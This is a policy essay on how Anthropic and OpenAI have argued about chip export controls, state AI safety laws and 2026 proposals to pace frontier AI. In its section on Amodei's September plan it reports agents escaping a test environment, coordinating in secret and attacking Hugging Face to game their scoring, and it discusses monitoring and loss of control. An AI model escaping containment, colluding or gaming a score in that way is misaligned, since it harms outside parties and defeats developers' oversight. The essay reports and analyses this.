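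Anthropic is right about chip controls if China will develop its own chips at the same pace with or without Nvidia's. Nvidia's position depends on its sales slowing Huawei meaningfully. Nobody has shown that they do, though a state-led industry can still develop more slowly when its best customers prefer a foreign product. The loss to Nvidia is easier to judge, and at the June hearing Krishnamoorthi displayed a chart showing that the company's revenue climbed to new highs after the controls began.

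### The 2028 paper

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the fullest version of its case. It contrasts two futures. In one, Washington has tightened the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability released in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules, Chinese models are a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centers serve much of the world. They can do so partly because China uses American chips at home and exports its own, which is the opposite of what the argument about dependence predicts.

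Anthropic's figures suggest that America has a large lead in computing power, but the size of that lead is uncertain. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study put America's advantage over China's whole AI sector at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens the controls. Chhabra had told the Senate that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's and that American companies likely made about a hundred times as many, which would imply a gap of roughly 400 to 1. These comparisons cover different years and companies, but the range is still wide for such an important figure.

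These figures suggest that China is very short of chips, yet its models are only months behind American ones. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them in Southeast Asia and copy American models. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which supports the claim about smuggling. But following a leader may also take much less computing power than leading does, in which case closing the loopholes would widen the gap by less than Anthropic hopes.

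Anthropic asked for three things, none of which would restrict the company itself: tighter chip and equipment controls with more money for enforcement, action against the copying of American models, and support for exporting American AI.

The paper does not mention loss of control, and despite its length it has only two short passages on safety. One repeats the argument that a lead gives more time for safety, warning that a close race would discourage testing and regulation. The other supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and predicts that they will go best when America is far ahead. Elsewhere Anthropic writes of "risks to humanity", but these come from authoritarian governments that have powerful AI. Neither of the paper's two future scenarios includes an AI system escaping the control of the people who built it.

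Clark had used AI that designs its own successor as an example of something that could go wrong. The emphasis is different in the 2028 paper, where Anthropic observes that frontier models "will help build their own successors" in explaining why a lead in computing power grows over time.

Anthropic wrote the paper to influence policy, but a lawmaker who read only it would not learn that the company fears its own technology. A paper about competition with China doesn't have to cover every danger, and Amodei had discussed loss of control at length in an essay four months earlier.

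### Distillation

The copying Anthropic complained about is called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect Claude's answers in bulk and use them to reproduce its abilities at a fraction of the cost. It wants Congress to clarify that this is illegal and to make it easier for American companies to share information about such campaigns with each other and the government.

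American developers agree about distillation far more than they did about the diffusion rule on chips in March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all publicly complained about it. Mahmood, an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House China committee that xAI had too, and cited a letter on "American-Led, Democratic AI" that OpenAI had sent the committee in February 2026. The agreement is unsurprising, because a developer loses money directly when a competitor copies its model, whereas chip controls affect cloud companies and chip buyers differently.

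The government responded quickly to the complaint. The White House issued a memo, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

Open-weight models are a harder problem for this policy. Beall told the House committee that chip controls and open releases work against each other, because a Chinese company can download an American model and develop it further on the chips it already has. Anthropic also worries about Chinese releases, because anyone who downloads a model, including a terrorist, can remove whatever safeguards it has. But when Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark in writing whether Congress should consider licenses for open models, he answered only that the government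 should be able to test them.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic loses no sales to chip controls, and the controls may ease a shortage by keeping chips on the US market. Clark told the House committee that for two and a half years every frontier company had underestimated how much compute it would need. "We keep buying more compute than we have ever projected", he said.

Anthropic has made one sacrifice that is harder to explain by self-interest. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies worldwide whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted country. Until then, Chinese companies had been able to use Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Chhabra said that this put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest" and that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier developer had done the same. He gave no figure for the lost revenue, so the size of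 the sacrifice is unclear.

Shutting out Chinese-owned customers presumably also benefits Anthropic by making distillation somewhat harder. Chhabra also asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access across the whole industry, which would keep those customers from simply moving to OpenAI or Google. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have waited until the law required a ban. The ban is good evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about China, but much weaker evidence of how worried the company is that an AI system will escape human control, because a customer's nationality has little to do with that danger.

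### The bills before Congress

By the fall of 2026, lawmakers were pushing at least four bills on chip exports, each resembling something Anthropic had asked for. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes what the bills would do.

| Bill | What it would do | Anthropic's closest request |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Overwatch Act** | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | Keep the best chips out of China |
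| **Chip Security Act** | Make companies track where advanced chips are | Stop smuggling through other countries |
| **MATCH Act** | Press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines | Bring allied controls up to the American level |
| **Remote Access Security Act** | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad | Close the loophole for remote access |

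The resemblance does not prove influence. Several members of Congress had wanted such laws for years, and Beall, not Clark, had recommended the Remote Access Security Act by name at the June 2025 hearing. A scandal gave the bills their chance. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang, who has since returned to the job, also disputes it. Lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that the news made legislation more likely (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026), and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "a developing consensus".

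On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three of the measures to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. None of the measures is law yet, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain over them.

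The Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Chhabra had praised the administration for ruling those sales out a year earlier, so the ban would mainly turn existing policy into law. The bill would still allow H200 sales case by case, although Chhabra had asked senators to keep that chip out of China.

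## The China argument in fights over AI safety laws

The chip bills before Congress would bind Nvidia, cloud companies and their foreign customers, while state safety bills bind AI developers and can delay their products or expose them to lawsuits. A developer that fears its own technology has good reason to support such a safety law, but one that would prefer to avoid it can point out that China won't have to obey it.

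### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill covering models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have to set up a safety program before training such a model. Before using or releasing it, they would have to assess its risks, subject to an outside audit. A new state office would oversee this, and the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

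The bill's requirements were close to what Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a year earlier, except that they didn't include a license. But OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter of 21 August 2024, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security.

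Kwon's first reason was that federal agencies know more about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and states would compete with them for a small number of experts. His second was that a federal framework would help the country keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China", whereas SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The letter doesn't mention China anywhere else.

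Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the rules, but he did not say that any particular test or audit was unreasonable, or how long it would delay a model. His argument would have been stronger if Congress had been about to impose similar duties, but the federal measures he praised were mostly voluntary commitments, along with a bill to give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress.

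Anthropic's position was more complicated. In a first letter, on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators amended it. The company warned of cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems acting "autonomously in destructive ways", and said that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. It then asked for changes that would make the bill much weaker:

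- The state would drop the new office and most enforcement before harm occurs.
- Companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but could decide what went into it.
- After a catastrophe, the quality of a company's plan would help determine whether it was liable.
- Companies would have 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours.

The letter mentioned American competitiveness three times but never China. Its main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. That is a fair reason not to write detailed tests into law. But liability is the weakest deterrent against the largest harms, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A year earlier, Dario Amodei had asked for mandatory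 tests even if they slowed the whole industry.

Legislators adopted many of the changes. On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Amodei also answered OpenAI's main argument in this second letter (Anthropic, 2024). He agreed that national security risks might in theory be a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He wrote that serious misuse might be only one to three years away and that California could draw on the AI Safety Institute's guidance. Nearly two years later, Congress had not passed a national law on frontier safety.

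### Investors, startups and China

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers at the time, used the China argument far more prominently. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. The firm also paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, has called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI, so the slogan may have been sincere.

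Other opponents focused more on California. Google warned that the state would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, and Meta said the bill would deter innovation there, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with the incubator Y Combinator saying the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's trade association, refers to American leadership without naming China.

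These arguments about California don't establish the one about China. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin takes tax revenue from California but stays in the United States. Andreessen Horowitz did warn of losing developers to other countries, "including China", but gave no example of one that might go there. Its examples were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved headquarters or built new sites in other American states. It also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union. This suggests that regulation can keep products off a market, but neither company had stopped developing AI.

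Some of the campaign's claims were wrong. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the firm said developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be dangerous, although the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Legislators later lowered the standard to "reasonable care". The venture capital association quoted a stricter standard, apparently from an older draft, two weeks after Anthropic described the newer wording.

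Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about costs. Several startups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models, so the bill's threshold would not have exempted every young company. Rising training costs would also have brought more of them under the bill over time.

Not everyone at the companies agreed with their position on the bill. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Elon Musk personally supported it. More than a hundred AI researchers also backed it, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15.

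Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He did not mention China, and he rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. He wrote that a California-only rule might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

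So Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but disagreed with its main argument. He began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he wrote about protecting innovation, but nothing in the message suggests that fear of China led to the veto. A veto message is a political document, though, and he may have had reasons he left out.

### Three laws that the companies came to accept

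In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which required much less than his earlier bill. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They don't have to meet a state safety standard before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, but SB 315 also requires audits.

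| | OpenAI | Anthropic | What changed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, California** | Opposed it, August 2024 | Support only if amended, July 2024; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, August 2024 | Legislators narrowed enforcement before harm and dropped the new office |
| **SB 53, California** | Lobbied against it in 2025; asked to strengthen it, August 2026 | Endorsed it, September 2025 | Legislators set out new disclosure duties three days before Anthropic's endorsement |
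| **RAISE Act, New York** | Praised it, July 2026 | Helped pass it, by Amodei's account | New York removed an audit requirement |
| **SB 315, Illinois** | Supported it, May 2026 | Supported it, May 2026 | Legislators clarified the audit rules and delayed the deadline to 2028 |

While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Governor Newsom to let companies comply with state law by signing the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He repeated his argument from March that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies and so help Chinese ones. He also asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if similar rules had held back California's aerospace industry.

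The comparison is hard to take seriously, because OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which Lehane said already contained requirements similar to those California was considering. If that was true, SB 53 would mostly have made OpenAI report the same things twice. A sensible law would avoid that nuisance, but duplicate reporting would hardly decide a race with China. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, other industry opponents complained in private about needless paperwork and the loss of trade secrets, which are more ordinary and proportionate objections.

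An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) shows that amendments of 5 September added the new disclosure duties. Anthropic waited for these changes and endorsed the bill on 8 September. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates", and said it would formalize what several leading developers already did. The company therefore gave up little by endorsing it.

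Still, the law could change how companies behave later. Anthropic argued that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with each other. This shared-threat argument is about competition between American companies, and it applies whether or not China is racing. Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

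New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement along with the disclosure rules. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, blames industry influence for the audit requirement's removal. The remaining law still requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic had called a deadline that short a distraction in 2024, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* later listed RAISE among the laws his company had helped to pass.

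In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic initially backed competing bills in Illinois, Munis (2026) reported. The one OpenAI backed, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. His explanation is harder to accept because he had asked the White House for protection from liability a year earlier.

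By May, both companies were testifying for SB 315. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI had asked for some of the amendments. The changes clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

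Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether a company is keeping its own commitments, so a company that promises little can pass easily. An audit also can't stop a company from releasing a model.

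In 2026, Lehane praised the states he had warned about the year before. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane still wrote about democratic AI and American leadership, but he did not name China.

In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The month before, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident explains the August request, but not OpenAI's support for SB 315 in May. OpenAI had by then failed to get a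 federal override of state laws, and matching state laws were its next best option.

The August request had a downside for OpenAI, which said that better security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI was already paying for that security, and a law would make its competitors pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the rules could protect established companies from competition but might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

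### Who should make the rules

Companies and lawmakers also fought over whether states should be allowed to pass AI laws at all. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from state laws. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium. The Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

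Amodei had argued in the New York Times against the moratorium, saying that ten years was far too long for a technology moving so fast. He wanted a federal disclosure standard, and Anthropic objected to removing state laws before anything had replaced them.

OpenAI kept asking for national rules, writing in August 2025 that some of the 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). The chief executive of the Meta-funded American Edge Project made the link to China explicit, saying that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

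After Congress refused to preempt state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. In November, while another attempt at preemption was under discussion, the California Attorney General (2025) urged congressional leaders to leave state laws alone, arguing that California had combined regulation with a thriving AI industry. In December Trump signed an order that described a race with adversaries for AI supremacy, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed RAISE the same month. Illinois legislators said they went ahead with SB 315 because the federal government had not acted.

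The federal proposals of 2026 made the choice less stark. Lehane praised a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as a productive step. He wanted the federal government to test the most advanced models and said companies should face clear requirements on audits, incident reports, security and whistleblowers. He wrote that state and federal efforts should "reinforce one another", but he still wanted states to leave major national security risks to the federal government. By then, Anthropic had asked for mandatory federal testing.

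The case for a single national law doesn't depend on competition with China. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can set the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote for its legislature. States may define a frontier model or a reportable incident differently. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a company may have to work out which deadline applies while dealing with a dangerous incident. States also lack the classified information needed for some tests. Large companies can hire lawyers to handle differing state rules more easily than startups can.

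The three frontier laws are quite similar in practice, though lawyers disagree about how similar. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "essentially a national framework". The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so most startups are exempt for now. Jeremy Kudon, who represents startups, expects more companies to cross the threshold as the industry grows.

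National rules, strict or weak, could solve the problems caused by inconsistent state laws. Those problems are therefore not a reason to oppose strong safety duties, although companies have often cited them when opposing bills that contained such duties.

### Would safety rules hand China the lead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security should come first, then asks whether deregulation would improve it. In his view, the China argument for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down considerably, and that the extra speed makes a country safer.

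On the first, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, deregulation gives only a brief advantage. But his opponents can use the same numbers to argue that even a short delay might lose such a small lead.

How much a delay matters depends on whether it slows research or only postpones release. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones and a law requires a six-week test before each release. If researchers keep working on the next model during the test, customers get each model six weeks later, but research continues at the same pace and the delays don't add up. If the law also stops training, or the company needs revenue from one model to pay for the next, the lead could shrink with each model.

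On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He compares AI safety rules to environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a company can sell a cleaner car but may get nothing to sell from months spent checking an AI system for signs of deception.

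The companies' own statements are better evidence. In 2024, after using its own safety plan for two major launches, Anthropic said that plans like those in SB 1047 were a reasonable burden for any company able to train such expensive models. OpenAI and Anthropic now both support disclosure laws that match much of what they already do, so these laws can't plausibly give China the lead. That isn't true of every possible law, because OpenAI's account of its security work in 2026 shows that stronger precautions do slow research.

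Abiri warns that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier in the coming years, and would later encourage companies to deploy systems they can't control. A country that gains a few months by weakening oversight may end up less safe. This is his strongest point, because OpenAI's letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 don't compare the danger of a Chinese lead with the danger each law was meant to reduce. But the point holds only if the law reduces that danger. Newsom thought SB 1047 might not, and a disclosure law does so only indirectly.

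### The campaign money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) called Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". According to Transformer, it also promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

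Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (2025) lists OpenAI among the backers, but Transformer names Brockman, OpenAI's president. The difference matters because OpenAI later praised RAISE. Brockman's money doesn't prove that the company secretly opposed the law, but a legislator hearing OpenAI support a safety law could also see its president funding a campaign against the law's sponsor.

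In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million corporate donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group also supports export controls on chips to keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. Anthropic thus funded both messages, though in this case the call to beat rivals came with support for safety laws.

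## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

None of the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois lets an official stop the release of an AI model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a federal law that would allow this. By September he wanted every frontier developer to slow down. In November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

These requests would restrict the companies that made them. But Amodei kept the chip controls in every version of his plan, which depends on them more than it seems to.

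### June: terms for a pause and a coalition of democracies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came out on 4 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Anthropic said this had not happened and might never happen, but published internal figures to show how far the work had moved in that direction. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase. In one safety research project, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

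Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the paper, thought the world should have the option to slow down or pause. They set demanding terms for a pause that would mean anything:

- Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.
- The agreement would have to say what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

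They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the means of verification existed and other leading developers also stopped. This expectation is weaker than a promise, and it doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until somebody builds the verification system. They admitted that verifying a pause would be harder than checking nuclear weapons, because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. They also thought a pause by one company would achieve little beyond changing which company was ahead.

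The paper never names China. It refers to "geopolitical pressures" and to a bad actor who might use a slowdown to get ahead secretly, but it proposes the same terms for a pause for everyone. In practice, Anthropic was not neutral. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports from that month that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

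In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorizes and inspects.

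Anthropic would have to submit its own models and could lose a product if one failed. Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory tests in 2023, then supported disclosure laws for two years. He said disclosure had "felt like all that was possible" while the dangers were still hypothetical. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, convinced him that the dangers were no longer hypothetical.

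The last part of the essay is about geopolitics. Amodei thought a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share chips and chipmaking machines among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, share the economic benefits of AI and refuse to use AI for repression. He hoped the whole world would eventually join.

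This plan adds safety rules to the "entente" of his 2024 essay. The Decoder, a news site, called it "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The safety rules would apply only to members of the coalition. A country outside would get no chips and would not have to test its models, so a careless Chinese developer would remain a danger unless the shortage of chips held it back. China could join only by giving up AI-powered repression, which would mean dismantling much of its surveillance of its own citizens.

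### July: a petition with no enemy in it

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives its full text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that AI research might soon become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

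Pacing means limiting how fast AI's capabilities advance without halting the work. The signatories asked for the means to do this "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) put it, but did not yet ask for pacing itself. The statement therefore binds no one, and because it only requests tools for checking, it leaves open who would use them.

People who agree on little else signed this modest request. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed, according to a count that used LinkedIn to estimate each company's size. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz thought Elon Musk's company was the only conspicuous absence.

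The text describes other countries only as participants in the same race. The signatories wrote that each company and each country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Micah Carroll of OpenAI added in a comment that probably no nation would win an international race to the bottom. This shared-threat message is nearly the same as in 2023, but it now includes a request.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, complained that the wording was too soft. The signatories spoke of buying time to "address emerging risks", which could mean models that hack other companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it had to be, because a blunter text would have lost signatures.

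Amodei was still stressing the rivalry that summer. Shortly before the petition appeared, Anthropic published a statement on open-weight models. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Amodei used it to warn of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's and to call for a crackdown on distillation.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies increasingly agreed they might have to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would still risk falling behind its competitors.

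### September: two reasons to slow down

Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for the slowdown itself. Amodei gave two reasons.

The first was the speed of AI research. Since about that summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

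The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mostly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

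Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents will cooperate against their developer's wishes and attack outsiders to get a better score, even without any wish to harm people. It provides no evidence that their successors will be able to seize the internet within a year. Amodei based that part of his forecast on his first reason, the acceleration.

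He also wrote that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" for research on how AI goes wrong, and argued that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous.

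Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", according to Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis also agreed publicly that day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

Musk's three-word agreement commits his company to nothing, and none of his employees had been prominent among the July signatories. Three days after the essay, Leicht and Singer (2026) observed in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the rest of the industry had hardly engaged with the substance of Amodei's ideas. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

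### The three steps

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's staff.

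The mechanism would fix a weakness of the tests he had proposed in June. A test before release can't catch a model that causes harm during training, as OpenAI's agents did, but an evaluator who reads the company's logs and internal messages might. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and asked governments to require it of them. By November it had started working with embedded evaluators.

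This was the only part of the September plan that bound Anthropic immediately. It required the company to give up some secrecy and risk embarrassment, but it didn't limit how fast the company could build. The evaluators would make it possible to verify a promise to slow down, but that promise is part of the second step.

In that step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Competitors who agree to restrict what they make may break antitrust law, so Amodei said the companies would need government support. They would also need to choose what to limit, and the options Leicht and Singer list include what a model can do, how much computing power a company uses, and how it divides that power between serving customers and developing new systems. Computing power is easier to measure, but a company that finds a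 better algorithm could advance quickly while staying under the limit. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly but depends on tests that can miss some capabilities.

If only some companies joined, the slowdown might achieve little. Leicht and Singer warn that one major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. Amodei proposes to deal with that problem domestically through a law, which he had wanted since 2023.

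In the third step, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Stan reports that in the same essay Amodei asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, stop smuggling, and end Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later combined coordination and restrictions in one step, in which the United States would pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

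He did not expect to complete the steps strictly in order, and he thought some would be much harder than others. The September essay does not propose evaluators like those in the first step for Chinese companies, although an agreement on pace would need something similar.

### How much time a lead can buy

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that, acting alone, democracies could slow down only by the size of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

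An example shows how tight this ceiling is. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies lead by eight months and Chinese companies keep moving at the speed American ones used to. If the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety work. If they drop only to three-quarters speed, the Chinese catch up after 32 months, during which the Americans make 24 months' worth of progress and again gain eight months.

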